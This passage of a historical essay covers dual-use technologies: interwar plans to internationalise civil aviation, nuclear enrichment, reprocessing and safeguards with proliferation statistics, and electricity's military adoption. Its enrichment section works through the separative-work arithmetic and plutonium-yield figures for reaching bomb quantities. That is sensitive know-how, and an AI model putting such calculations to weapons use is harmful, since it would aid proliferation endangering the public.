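Civil aviation then gave German rearmament a head start. Deutsche Luft Hansa, the subsidized airline founded in January 1926, gave pilots experience of long routes, night flying and instrument flying. One of its directors, Erhard Milch, ran the build-up of the new air force as state secretary in the Air Ministry from 1933. The air force's first bomber units were equipped with converted Ju 52s. Foreign trade also helped. Time reported that Britain had sold Germany 80 aircraft engines, and that the British government replied curtly when the French embassy suggested the engines would suit bombers.

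The German army began secretly training military pilots at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union in 1925, a year before the limits ended, and after 1933 Hitler's government spent heavily on purpose-built aircraft. The end of the limits therefore did not produce the Luftwaffe by itself. The airline saved the planners some years of training and gave them a stopgap bomber, but a large air force still required a government determined to build one.

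### The Geneva proposals

By the time the Disarmament Conference opened at Geneva in February 1932, its preparatory commission had accepted that states could not limit air forces without also stopping the military use of civil aircraft. Restricting airliners as the Allies had restricted German ones would have held back civil aviation everywhere, so France suggested changing who owned the airliners instead.

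The League of Nations' *Proposals of the French Delegation* (1932) set out the plan on 5 February, three days after the disarmament conference opened. States and their citizens could keep civil aircraft below a certain weight. Only an international air service under the League could own heavier ones, and the League could requisition these at any time. The heaviest bombers would go to an international air force. States could keep medium bombers only if they promised to lend them to the League against an aggressor, but could keep and use light ones freely. A country bombed in breach of the rules could use all its aircraft once it had notified the League.

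The French left all the weight limits blank, writing x, y and z tons. In their April memorandum, they admitted that governments might have to limit engine power as well as weight. They described the organisation in more detail. International Air Transport Unions would own the large aircraft, companies with pilots from many countries would fly them, and each country's factories would receive a fair share of the orders. But the airfields would remain national property, so on the eve of a war much of the international fleet would be in the countries about to fight, protected only by their promise not to seize it.

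*Technological Internationalism* (Zaidi, 2021), a summary of Zaidi's book on aviation and atomic energy, places the French plan within a wider movement to give the League its own airline and air force. The book, *Technological Internationalism and World Order* (2021), explains that the movement's supporters, who did not want to ban the aeroplane, thought an international airline would bind countries together through trade and an international air force would enforce the peace. They trusted international experts to run both. Zaidi rejects the idea that fear alone drove them, and argues in a later chapter that the proposals also reflected British enthusiasm for aviation and British strength in it.

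Some supporters tried to stop governments from seizing the aircraft. Holman describes a 1934 plan in which Noel Baker proposed an international force of 1,000 fighters based in smaller countries such as Sweden and Spain, where no powerful government could easily capture them. He put the cost at £20 million a year, a fifth of what Europe was spending on national air forces. Another committee designed a single company, World Airways, that would own every civil aircraft. No country could supply more than a tenth of its staff, and the company could withdraw its aircraft from countries in a crisis. Ordinary people would buy shares at post offices, and since the company could not insure its aircraft against war, shareholders would lose money if war broke out anywhere.

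The delegates at Geneva made less progress. In May 1932 Germany proposed that the conference treat all military aviation as offensive and either abolish it or put it under international control. The Air Commission voted this down by 22 to 7, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Air Armaments* (1932). The commission agreed only that all air armaments could be used offensively to some extent. In July the conference agreed to abolish bombing from the air, on condition that governments first agreed on how to enforce the ban. One requirement was an international regime for large civil aircraft, with an exception for regions where it was unsuitable. That October, Madariaga's *Report Submitted to the Bureau on the Question of Air Forces* (1932) stated only that a new committee should work out the details.

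In February 1933 Anthony Eden, speaking for Britain, argued that abolishing air forces would require international control of civil aviation. The American delegate, Hugh Gibson, replied that his country's geography made such control neither feasible nor desirable, as the newspaper report *Control of Aviation* records. On 3 April the United States, Canada, Argentina and Japan declared the idea unacceptable outside Europe. In 1934 an MP asked which governments had opposed it in principle, and the foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, cited only that declaration (Hansard, 1934).

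Britain also had doubts about internationalization. In a question recorded in Hansard, one MP asked how it would affect aircraft makers and Imperial Airways, the British airline. The Conservative MP Harold Balfour stressed aviation's importance to the Empire and pressed for a long inquiry first (Hansard, 1933). J.M. Spaight, a lawyer at the Air Ministry, thought no country would let the League decide between peace and war. Britain also wanted to keep bombing for what it called police purposes in outlying regions, as the Royal Air Force was doing in Iraq.

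Germany walked out of the conference in October 1933, and the talks faded away the following year. In March 1935 Hitler's government announced that it had an air force. That June, Eden was asked about reviving the aviation plans. He told Parliament that there was no use in resuming the discussions until governments had reached an understanding (Hansard 1935).

### Did the technology or the politics defeat control?

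The German limits suggest that the technology itself was to blame. The Allies had inspectors, a defeated opponent and precise numerical limits, yet they had to loosen the rules within three years and give them up within four. An airliner needed a useful load and range to make money, and the same features made it a possible bomber, so no weight limit could separate the two. The French logically concluded that states would have to give up ownership of airliners altogether. That was a lot to ask of governments that subsidized airlines for trade, prestige and empire. Even then, countries would still have had trained pilots and equipped factories that could be turned to military use.

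The Geneva talks, however, failed for political reasons before the technical difficulty of separating civil from military aircraft could stop them. The French plan would have given all large aircraft to the League, so it did not depend on telling an airliner from a bomber by its design. It failed to win support because France wanted security guarantees before it disarmed, while Germany wanted equal rights at once. The French proposals also included compulsory arbitration, a definition of the aggressor and international control of armaments agreements, each of which was hard to negotiate by itself. Japan had occupied Manchuria in 1931, and in March 1933 it gave notice that it would leave the League, a week before it signed the declaration against controlling civil aviation. The United States had never joined the League, and neither country was likely to put its aircraft under League command.

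Germany's motion of May 1932 shows how the two causes combined. It proposed banning all national air forces, a simple rule that inspectors could have checked fairly easily. But Germany had one of the largest airlines in Europe and no legal air force, so it would have given up nothing and gained a great deal. The other powers had a sound military reason to refuse, since airliners could carry bombs, but they would have worried about this much less if they had trusted Germany.

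Politics therefore explains the collapse of the conference better than technology does. If the powers had trusted one another, they could have accepted some risk from converted airliners, and they might have tried the French plan in Europe alone, since the four governments' declaration covered only regions outside Europe. But technology made the plan so demanding. It also left little time for trust to develop, because governments believed that bombers could destroy a city before diplomats could meet. Helena Swanwick, a British pacifist, added that a League air force might make a crisis worse, since a government that expected the League to rule against it would have a reason to attack first.

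Governments also overestimated the bomber. As Holman notes, the Second World War showed that aircraft alone could not win a war in the way Groves and others had predicted. The powers were no longer negotiating by the time purpose-built bombers had made the converted airliner a minor threat. The idea of an international air force survived in Article 45 of the United Nations Charter, which provides for members to hold air contingents ready for joint action, but the UN never formed such a force. After August 1945, Zaidi writes, the same internationalists proposed international control of atomic energy instead.

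## Nuclear fission and the materials that reactors and bombs share

Nuclear fission, like aviation, had a military industry before a civilian one. The United States began the Manhattan Project, its secret programme to build an atomic bomb, in June 1942. By 1944 it was running large reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, to make plutonium. The engineers had no use for the heat and discharged it into the Columbia River. The first test explosion was on 16 July 1945, three weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima. In 1954 the Soviet Union became the first country to connect a power reactor to its electricity grid, according to Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017).

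Several early power reactors also made plutonium for weapons. Britain's Calder Hall, which opened in 1956, sent electricity to the grid and plutonium to the weapons programme. French officials chose a reactor design for their power stations partly because it made good weapons plutonium without foreign supplies.

Zeng's term "weaponization" fits the 1940s well. From the mid-1950s, however, governments and companies sold reactors abroad for research and electricity, and a country without a weapons programme could use a civilian nuclear programme to start one.

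About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope (a variant of an element with its own atomic weight) that readily sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. The Hiroshima bomb used uranium that was mostly uranium-235, and the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium, which reactors make from uranium-238. A civilian industry can produce the uranium by enrichment or the plutonium by reprocessing spent reactor fuel.

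### Enrichment

Most power reactors run on uranium with 3% to 5% uranium-235, while weapon designers prefer about 90%. Uranium-235 is chemically identical to uranium-238, the main isotope in natural uranium, and differs from it in weight by little more than 1%, so plants have to separate the two by weight. Modern plants do this by spinning uranium gas in high-speed centrifuges. Each centrifuge raises the uranium-235 concentration only slightly, so operators connect many of them in a chain called a cascade.

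It seems natural to assume that fuel at 4.5% is a twentieth of the way to a bomb. In fact most of the work is already done. Engineers measure it in separative work units, using a function of the fraction x of uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the material approaches purity in either one. The work a plant does is the total V of what comes out minus the total V of what went in:

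Work = product × V(product) + waste × V(waste) − feed × V(feed)

Suppose a plant makes one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90% from natural uranium, which contains 0.711% uranium-235, and its waste contains 0.3%. Since no uranium-235 disappears, the plant needs (90 − 0.3) / (0.711 − 0.3), or about 218 kilograms of feed, and 217 kilograms become waste. V is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the waste and 4.869 for the feed, so the total is about 193 units.

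If the plant stops at 4.5% on the way, it has 21.4 kilograms, each of which took 6.23 units to produce. That is 133 units, or 69% of the total.

| Uranium-235 | Uranium still in process, per final kilogram | Work done so far | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 218 kg | 0 | 0% |
| 4.5% (reactor fuel) | 21.4 kg | 133 units | 69% |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 174 units | 90% |
| 90% | 1 kg | 193 units | 100% |

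The early steps of enrichment take the most work because that is when the plant has the most material to process. By the time the uranium reaches 4.5% uranium-235, the plant has removed nine-tenths of the original uranium.

A large power reactor uses roughly 20 tonnes of fuel a year. A plant that supplies it with uranium enriched to 4.5% needs a capacity of about 125,000 units of enrichment work a year, which is modest by commercial standards but very large by military ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, or about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90%. Starting from 600 kilograms of its own fuel, the plant could make that much with about 1,660 more units, or five days of its capacity. In practice it would take longer, because the operators would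 have to rearrange the cascades. Other specialists would still have to build the weapon.

Iran shows how materials shared by reactors and bombs make a country's intent hard to judge. *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy* (Fuhrmann, 2008), a dissertation on nuclear trade, describes how Iran began seeking enrichment in the late 1980s and could always say that it wanted reactor fuel. In November 2007 American intelligence agencies concluded with high confidence that Iran had stopped its weapons programme in 2003, but its civilian enrichment continued. The dispute went on for many years after that finding, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States used military force against Iran's nuclear programme, as the foreword to a Belfer Center report on proliferation recounts.

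### Plutonium and reprocessing

Any reactor that contains uranium-238 makes plutonium, because uranium-238 atoms absorb neutrons and turn into plutonium over the following days. Plutonium is a different element from uranium, so a chemical plant can extract it from used fuel without the laborious separation of isotopes. Civilian programmes use this extraction, called reprocessing, to recycle the plutonium as fuel and to reduce waste. Reprocessing plants are expensive because used fuel is so radioactive that workers must handle it by remote control behind thick shielding. Miller points out that small nuclear energy programmes can rarely justify the cost, so a country with one or two reactors arouses suspicion when it orders a reprocessing plant.

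A reactor that runs on natural uranium makes about one gram of plutonium for each megawatt-day of heat, meaning one megawatt sustained for a day. A 40-megawatt research reactor running at full power therefore makes about 40 grams a day, or about 14.6 kilograms in a year without stopping. At 70% of full output, which is more realistic, it would make about 10 kilograms a year.

The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of plutonium as 8 kilograms, the amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. This allows for losses in manufacture, and the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kilograms. The reactor makes 8 kilograms in 200 days at full power, so a reactor that has no generator attached and that scientists can use for genuine research can make roughly one bomb's worth of plutonium a year.

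A large power reactor makes far more plutonium, more than 200 kilograms a year. Its operators leave the fuel in for several years to get the most energy out of it. Over that time, other plutonium isotopes build up, which make a bomb harder to design and less predictable. Miller notes that this plutonium can still be used in weapons.

### From international ownership to Atoms for Peace

American officials recognised the problem before anyone had built a nuclear power station. In early 1946 Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, led a committee on the international control of atomic energy. David Lilienthal, the head of a public electricity authority, led its board of consultants, which included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Miller quotes the board's report, in which the consultants wrote that atomic weapons and peaceful progress depended on "the same industry and same technology".

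The Acheson-Lilienthal report rejected a system in which countries promised not to build bombs and inspectors checked their plants, because the inspectors would have to work out what each government intended to do with equipment that had a legitimate use. It proposed instead that an international authority own the uranium mines and run every enrichment and reprocessing plant, while countries could keep less dangerous facilities. Anyone who found a national enrichment plant would then know it was a violation, even if its owner claimed it was only making reactor fuel. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that no government could gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its own soil.

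France had reasoned the same way about airliners in 1932, and both arguments had a similar weakness, because a government could still seize what was on its territory. The consultants also hoped that chemists could "denature" uranium and plutonium so that they would work in reactors but not in bombs. This worked much less well for plutonium than they expected.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch, who presented the proposal to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. The Baruch Plan added that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed that countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and work out the controls afterwards. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved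 the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union did not agree to it.

Each side was asking the other to take the larger risk. Under Baruch's sequence, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its own bomb project while only the United States had the bomb. Under the Soviet sequence, the Americans would have given up their bombs before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing. The plan failed because of mistrust, as the Geneva proposals had, although the technology was again the reason it had to require so much.

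The United States then tried to keep its nuclear technology secret. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 stopped it from sharing the technology even with Britain, its wartime partner. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 anyway, and Britain did so in 1952.

In his Atoms for Peace speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed a different bargain. Countries with nuclear material would contribute some of it to an international agency, which would make it available for electricity, medicine and farming. That agency, the IAEA, opened in 1957 but never became the large fuel bank Eisenhower had described. Suppliers mostly dealt directly with their customers, and the agency mainly promoted and inspected plants that national governments owned, an arrangement close to the one Acheson's consultants had rejected.

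Exports gave the suppliers influence. A 1957 National Security Council report, which Miller cites, argued that American leadership in peaceful nuclear technology would make other countries more willing to accept safeguards (checks that they were not diverting material to weapons). The Soviet Union similarly used fuel supplies to control its allies' programmes. But the exports also spread skills and equipment. In the 1960s the United States supplied Iran with a research reactor and weapons-grade uranium to fuel it.

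### India's test and the safeguards that followed

In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor at Trombay, near Bombay. The United States supplied the heavy water, which slows the neutrons so that the reactor can run on natural uranium. The reactor, called CIRUS, started up in 1960 and was rated at 40 megawatts, the size used in the calculation above. India promised to use it only for peaceful purposes, but the agreement did not give outside inspectors the right to check. In the mid-1960s India opened its own reprocessing plant nearby.

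On 18 May 1974, India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from CIRUS. Its government called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and said that it had kept its promise. The claim was not absurd, since some engineers at the time hoped to use such explosions to dig canals and release natural gas, but the device would have worked equally well as a weapon. Canada suspended its nuclear cooperation with India and ended it in 1976. The two countries did not sign a new agreement until 2010.

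Fuhrmann uses India to show how assistance can create an interest in weapons as well as the means to make them. He quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote that India received most of its Canadian and American help before it had shown a strong interest in explosives. But India also had reason to fear China, which defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964, and the CIRUS reactor made it possible to act on that fear. The case therefore does not settle whether the assistance created India's interest in weapons or only the means to make them.

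By 1974 a stronger inspection system existed, but India had stayed outside it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, requires members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. It also bans them from carrying out nuclear explosions of any kind, including ones they call peaceful. In return, Article 4 guarantees them the right to peaceful nuclear technology, which can include enrichment and reprocessing.

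Safeguards work like an audit. The operator of a plant declares how much uranium and plutonium has come in, gone out and stayed. Inspectors compare these records with their own measurements, and seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved material between visits. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of separated plutonium, which is 8 kilograms, within about a month. Losses are easier to detect at a reactor, where inspectors can count fuel assemblies, than at a reprocessing plant, where much of the material is in liquid form. If such a plant extracts 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and can measure it only to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

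After the Indian test, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common conditions for sales. During the 1970s the United States also opposed plans to export enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. All five said they wanted it for their energy programmes. Miller reports that in every case American pressure at least partly succeeded in stopping the exports or tightening the safeguards. In 1978 Congress required foreign buyers of American nuclear goods to accept safeguards on all their nuclear plants, including any they had built themselves. The other suppliers adopted this rule in 1992.

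Iraq, a member of the treaty, exposed another gap. It admitted inspectors to the sites it had declared, but after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, it acquired enrichment technology largely without outsiders' knowledge. The 1991 Gulf War revealed this, and in 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared sites and test for traces of nuclear material.

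Suppliers also set aside their rules to pursue other interests. In 2005 the United States agreed to resume civilian nuclear trade with India, which by then had nuclear weapons and still had not signed the treaty. Fuhrmann attributes the decision to Washington's wish for a partner against China.

### Does civilian nuclear technology lead to weapons?

Everyone in this debate accepts that a civilian programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but researchers disagree about whether countries that receive civilian nuclear help seek one more often. Two political scientists have tested this on data covering most of the world since the 1950s, and their results seem to contradict each other.

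In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) analyses more than 2,000 agreements between 1950 and 2000 in which one country promised another nuclear technology, material or training for peaceful use. He concludes that recipients were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced threats to their security. He argues that even training scientists raises the risk.

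The main analysis in the dissertation that preceded the article covers 5,597 country-years (one country observed for one year) and controls for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and form of government. Each additional agreement raises a country's chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year by 11%. In Miller's data, only about one country in 400 without a weapons programme starts one in any year, so an 11% increase would make it about one in 370. Having a military rival raises the chance by 868%, or nearly tenfold.

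But agreements accumulate over time, and Argentina's rose from 15 in 1968 to 23 in 1978, the year it began its weapons programme by one common dating. Fuhrmann puts the resulting increase at 88%, which is 11% for each of the eight new agreements. In the kind of model he uses, the increases should be multiplied, not added, which gives about 130%.

There are reasons to be cautious about the 11% estimate. It passes only a loose test of statistical significance, although a second set of dates for the weapons programmes gives 12% and passes the usual test. When Fuhrmann leaves out all the other factors, the effect falls below 2%, so the result depends heavily on what the model includes. Germany received 171 agreements, Japan 122 and Italy 112, yet none of them is on either of his lists of countries with weapons programmes. India, which built a bomb, received 39. Causation may also run the other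 way, because a government that wants a bomb has good reason to seek peaceful nuclear help. The dissertation finds that countries pursuing weapons were more likely to receive nuclear technology. Fuhrmann tries to separate the two effects by estimating them together, but this is difficult with so few weapons programmes in the data.

Miller asks whether a country with a power reactor in operation or under construction is more likely to start a weapons programme. His main data cover 1954 to 2000. Countries with an operating reactor started weapons programmes in 0.17% of country-years, compared with 0.25% for other countries. When he also counts reactors under construction, the countries with reactors have the higher rate, 0.51% against 0.20%. This second comparison rests on few starts, about four in 780 country-years against eleven in 5,418.

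Wealthy industrial countries are more likely to build both reactors and bombs, so Miller also adjusts for such differences. He runs nine versions of his analysis, and none shows a statistically significant effect in either direction. In the version that includes reactors under construction and adjusts for economic and industrial capacity, an energy programme raises the odds of seeking weapons by 40%, while industrial capacity multiplies them by seven. Miller acknowledges that a real effect would be hard to detect with so few cases. His results are therefore better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one.

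The sequence of events supports him more clearly. Twenty-eight countries had energy programmes and did not pursue weapons between 1945 and 2009. Of the countries that did pursue weapons after 1954, only Argentina had a working power reactor beforehand, and historians dispute whether Argentina wanted a bomb. Among countries that began a weapons programme, four of the nine with an energy programme acquired a bomb (44%), as did three of the eight without one (38%). North Korea is counted in the second group but could belong in the first, because an international consortium briefly began building it a power reactor. Moving it would change the rates to 50% and 29%.

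Miller offers two explanations for why easier access to the technology did not produce more bombs. The first is that an energy programme attracts attention. He examined 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of countries that were pursuing weapons. The agencies underestimated progress in 15% of the assessments of countries with energy programmes and in 52% of the others. But they also overestimated progress in 48% of the assessments of countries with energy programmes, so these programmes made them more alarmed but hardly more accurate. Alarm may still be enough to bring pressure. Countries pursuing weapons faced American sanctions in 29% of the years when they had an energy programme and in 9% of the years when they did not.

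Miller's other explanation is dependence on foreign fuel. When he wrote, 31 countries had working energy programmes, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. In the late 1940s, Sweden planned to produce electricity and get weapons plutonium as a by-product. By the early 1960s its reactors relied on American heavy water, and the cheapest way forward was to buy American enriched uranium, which came with inspections. Using the programme for weapons would have put the electricity at risk. In Taiwan, most officials at a meeting in 1977 favoured accepting American demands because they expected nuclear plants to supply half the island's electricity, and the United States controlled the fuel. Taiwan and South Korea both gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s. Miller concedes that both were friends of the United States and also relied on it for protection, so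 the threat to their fuel was only part of the pressure.

Neither restraint stopped South Africa or Pakistan, which both used energy programmes to justify plants that later made weapons material. A government that wants secrecy may do better without an energy programme. Israel built a reactor and a reprocessing plant with French help, though it had no power stations to justify them. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq. It judged that Iraq would have to buy a large foreign reactor, preferably a power reactor, to have a bomb by the 1990s, but Iraq chose enrichment instead.

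Fuhrmann and Miller can both be right, because they measure different things. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements about nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. Miller leaves out research reactors because many countries have one without planning to generate nuclear power. CIRUS was a research reactor, so Fuhrmann counts the assistance that led most directly to a bomb, while Miller counts only India's separate power stations. Training and a research reactor give a country skills, and possibly plutonium, without making its economy depend on foreign fuel. A power station adds that dependence and draws more foreign attention.

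The controls also shaped the record that both of them study. According to Miller, the link between nuclear energy and weapons is weak largely because governments feared a strong one and introduced inspections, export conditions and threats to cut off fuel. His figures therefore cover civilian nuclear power that spread under supervision, and we cannot tell from them how many countries would have built bombs if suppliers had sold reactors, enrichment plants and reprocessing plants to anyone who could pay.

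## Electricity, and why states take civilian technologies into military use

Armed forces started using electricity for small jobs while engineers were still working out how to sell it to the public. The French used searchlights during the siege of Paris in 1870–71 to reveal the Prussian positions at night. The Royal Navy was firing some of its guns electrically by the early 1870s. In 1898 the forts of New York harbour received generators to power their searchlights, and in 1905 the US government bought 1,300 telephone sets for military use. Ding and Dafoe argue that these changes together amounted to a revolution in warfare, although none of them looked like one on its own.

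Ding and Dafoe theorize that a general-purpose technology changes armed forces in a different way from a new weapon. A submarine affects war mainly by sinking ships, whereas electricity affects signalling, lighting, gunnery, transport and much else, so its total effect is hard to predict. That effect takes decades, because armed forces, like factory owners, have to reorganize around the technology. Electricity also makes factories more productive, which lets a country make more of every weapon, including those that use no electricity. Ding and Dafoe expect countries with a strong civilian industry to gain most, because civilian industry does most of the work of developing the technology.

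### The death rays that never came

Many people expected electricity to produce a war-winning weapon. In 1889 one trade journal imagined engines that would deliver electric shocks on the battlefield. Richard Gatling, who invented an early machine gun, thought an electrical machine that could kill a whole army at the flip of a switch would bring peace. In 1911 the magazine *Technical World* described the warfare of 1950, in which invisible currents would blow up ammunition stores and waves of electricity would burn everything for hundreds of miles.

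The idea lasted into the 1930s, when rumours that Germany had a death ray led the British Air Ministry to consult the physicist Robert Watson-Watt. As Ding and Dafoe recount, he thought such a ray unlikely and said he was working on the more promising problem of detecting objects by radio. Radar became one of the most important military uses of electricity. The American office that coordinated wartime research spent $128 million of its $457 million budget on radar and ways to counter it, more than on anything else.

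Experts in the field made mistakes too. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who invented more than 130 devices, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". He also expected electric motors to drive most warships, but most navies kept mechanical drive for surface ships.

Ding and Dafoe take such errors as evidence that nobody can foresee what a general-purpose technology will do to war. Their own material suggests, more narrowly, that people who knew electrical equipment foresaw many of the jobs it would do but were poor at judging which ones would matter most. In 1886 Fiske correctly predicted that every warship and fort would soon have a complete electrical system to supply its lights, searchlights and motors. By 1890 the mayor of Kansas City could list aiming guns, firing torpedoes and driving submarines among electricity's uses.

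### Communications, fire control and factories

Electricity's most important military use was in communications. In 1904 the Russians jammed the radios of Japanese battleships, which Ding and Dafoe treat as the first use of electronic warfare. During the First World War the British tracked German ships by their radio signals and broke German diplomatic codes. Ding and Dafoe quote an assessment that radio intelligence was the most important single factor in defeating Germany's submarines, although convoys are the main factor in most accounts of that campaign.

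Electricity also changed naval gunnery. On older battleships, each gun crew aimed and fired independently. Under the new system, called director firing, officers measured the distance to the target with a range finder and sent it to the transmitting station, where men calculated the range for the guns and passed it on through electrical instruments. One person then fired all the guns with a single trigger. This made heavy guns effective at long range, which was the main advance of the dreadnought, a type of battleship Britain introduced in 1906. By 1914, about half the British battle fleet had director firing.

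The naval historian Arthur Hezlet counted the electric firing of guns among the "minor uses" of electricity in warships. Ding and Dafoe reply that the transformation came from many minor improvements added together. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to disprove, since almost any list of small uses would support it. Figures for electrical power on ships are better evidence. In the 1880s a first-class British ship had three dynamos, each supplying 200 amps at 80 volts, or 16 kilowatts. After the Second World War, a single generator supplied 1,000 kilowatts, as much as 62 of those dynamos. By 1960 electrical equipment made up 30% of the cost of a British warship.

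The argument about factories is weaker. Ding and Dafoe say that cheap and plentiful electricity drove increases in aircraft production in the First World War. Electric motors provided just under 5% of the power installed in American factories in 1899 and 55% in 1919. Britain had 154 aeroplanes in August 1914, and four years later its factories were making them at a rate of 30,000 a year. In the Second World War, the United States built more than 250,000 aircraft, more than Britain and Germany combined. But large government orders would greatly increase production however the factories were powered, and we can't separate the two effects using these figures.

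Ding and Dafoe also quote the energy historian Vaclav Smil, who credits the American victory partly to a 46% rise in energy use between 1939 and 1944. That figure includes fuels such as coal and oil as well as electricity. Economists also disagree about electricity's general effect on productivity. Ristuccia and Solomou compared electricity use in the factories of five countries and questioned whether it raised productivity. Petralia measured electrical patents instead and found a broad gain.

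### How long adoption took

To show that armed forces adopted electricity slowly, Ding and Dafoe date four uses of it:

| Military use | Invention it depended on | First equipment | First use in war | Wide adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval radio | Hertz's demonstration of radio waves, 1888 | British fleet, 1900 | 1904–05 | British network, still patchy, 1914 |
| Aircraft radio | The same | 1916–18 | First World War, with poor results | German air force, 1938 |
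| Electric firing of naval guns | Alternating-current motor, 1886 | Royal Navy, early 1870s | 1914–18 | Half the British battle fleet, 1914 |
| Electric army guns | The same | American miniguns, 1950s | Vietnam, 1960s | 10,000 American miniguns, 1960s |

Radio took 26 years to get from Hertz's laboratory to a patchy naval network, and another 24 to become standard in an air force. The dates for guns are less convincing. The Royal Navy fired guns electrically more than a decade before the motor that supposedly made this possible was invented. The minigun, a machine gun with barrels turned by an electric motor, also has little in common with a central trigger on a battleship.

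Ding and Dafoe contrast these delays with the submarine, which was not a general-purpose technology because it had almost no civilian uses and few military ones. The US Navy introduced the first modern submarine in 1900, and 13 years later all the leading navies had large submarine fleets. But the Royal Navy took only 14 years to get from its first radios to its network of 1914. Radio looks slower because Ding and Dafoe count from a laboratory experiment for radio but from the first good product for submarines. Electrically driven submarines appeared in the mid-1880s, and counting from then, the submarine took about 28 years.

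The spread of electricity from one service to another, and the resistance it met, support their case better. The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took about 15 years to do so fully, because senior officers thought it would weaken their authority at sea. A captain out of sight of land had made his own decisions, but with radio an official in Washington could send him orders.

Ding and Dafoe use this history to estimate how long AI will take. AI's main breakthroughs came in the early 2010s, and American factories took four decades to electrify, so if AI follows electricity's timetable, its full military effects may not appear until around the 2050s. Other writers they cite expected substantial effects within ten to twenty years. Ding and Dafoe also mention evidence that later general-purpose technologies have needed less time. AI could spread faster than electricity because much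 of its software runs on existing computers and networks, whereas electricity required new wiring and machinery in every building.

### Britain, Russia and the submarine

American forces learned early how much they depended on civilian electricians. Before the First World War, an electrician-sergeant in the US Army earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100. Fiske complained that most of the men who became good at electrical work left the navy for colleges and companies. The army also had to follow civilian technical standards. Until 1898 it used direct current in its coastal forts while industry was moving to alternating current. Separate power systems became increasingly expensive to maintain, so the army eventually switched to alternating current.

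Ding and Dafoe compare Britain with Russia to test whether civilian industry determines who benefits. Russia did not reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per person until 1930. At Tannenberg in August 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Russians lacked the equipment and training to encrypt their messages properly, so the Germans could read their marching orders. The Germans destroyed a Russian army and captured about 100,000 men.

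The Russian military had tried hard to avoid this weakness by training scientists, sending people abroad, subsidizing Russian companies and testing their equipment. It succeeded in one specialized area, electrically fired naval mines, and in 1877 a Japanese delegation visited its Mine School to learn from it. But Russia's electrical industry imported transformers and measuring instruments, and could not make them when the war cut off supplies.

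Russia was also poorer than Britain, and its armed forces may have been more conservative, but Ding and Dafoe use submarines to rule out these explanations for its lag. If either had been the cause, Russia should have fallen just as far behind in submarines. Instead, it entered the war with 18 diesel-electric submarines, and its newest classes were as good as foreign ones. In 1912 it launched the first submarine that could lay mines. British submarines sank 15 merchant ships in the Baltic during the war, and Russian submarines of one class sank eight there in 1916 and 1917. Ding and Dafoe explain that submarines needed a small group of specialists, while electrification needed engineers everywhere.

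The comparison is clever, but it changes the military service as well as the technology. Tannenberg was an army failure, while submarines belonged to the navy. The Russian navy ran the Mine School and jammed Japanese radios in 1904, so some of the difference may come from the services rather than the technologies. Submarines also ran on electric motors and batteries under water, which makes them partly a product of electrification. Ding and Dafoe note that the war exposed Russia's dependence on Germany for submarine engines.

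Germany would have been a harder test. Its electrical industry, which included Siemens and AEG, was one of the world's strongest, yet Britain is the early adopter in both naval rows of Ding and Dafoe's table. Russia's weak industry clearly held it back, but it is less clear that, among countries with strong industries, the one with the strongest industry gets the best-equipped armed forces.

### Five causes of military repurposing

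Armed forces adopted electricity without making electrification a goal, and often for different reasons than they adopted railways or aircraft. Five causes recur in the histories of these technologies.

States can cheaply take over civilian capacity that already exists. Congress could authorize the seizure of railways in 1862 because private companies had already built them. Ding and Dafoe report that in an American survey after the First World War, many leading electrical manufacturers estimated that 90–95% of their plants had worked to meet government needs. The War Industries Board also restricted civilian use of electricity in important industrial areas so that arms factories would have enough. If a government built this capacity for war alone, it would also have to pay for it in peacetime, when customers would otherwise cover the cost.

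Civilian and military users also need many of the same skills and materials, as with airline pilots and uranium enrichment plants. When the United States went to war with Spain in 1898, Eugene Griffin, a vice-president of General Electric, organized a volunteer corps of a thousand electricians and engineers, whom the army did not have to train from scratch.

Governments fear that a rival will be first to convert a civilian technology to military use. *Technological change and the international system*, a study of two centuries of technology adoption, finds that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is less concentrated in a few states. Its explanation is that greater competition makes leaders worry more about attack or coercion, so they do more to speed up adoption. The study covers technology adoption in general, so it is better evidence that this fear motivates governments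 than that it led to any particular military conversion.

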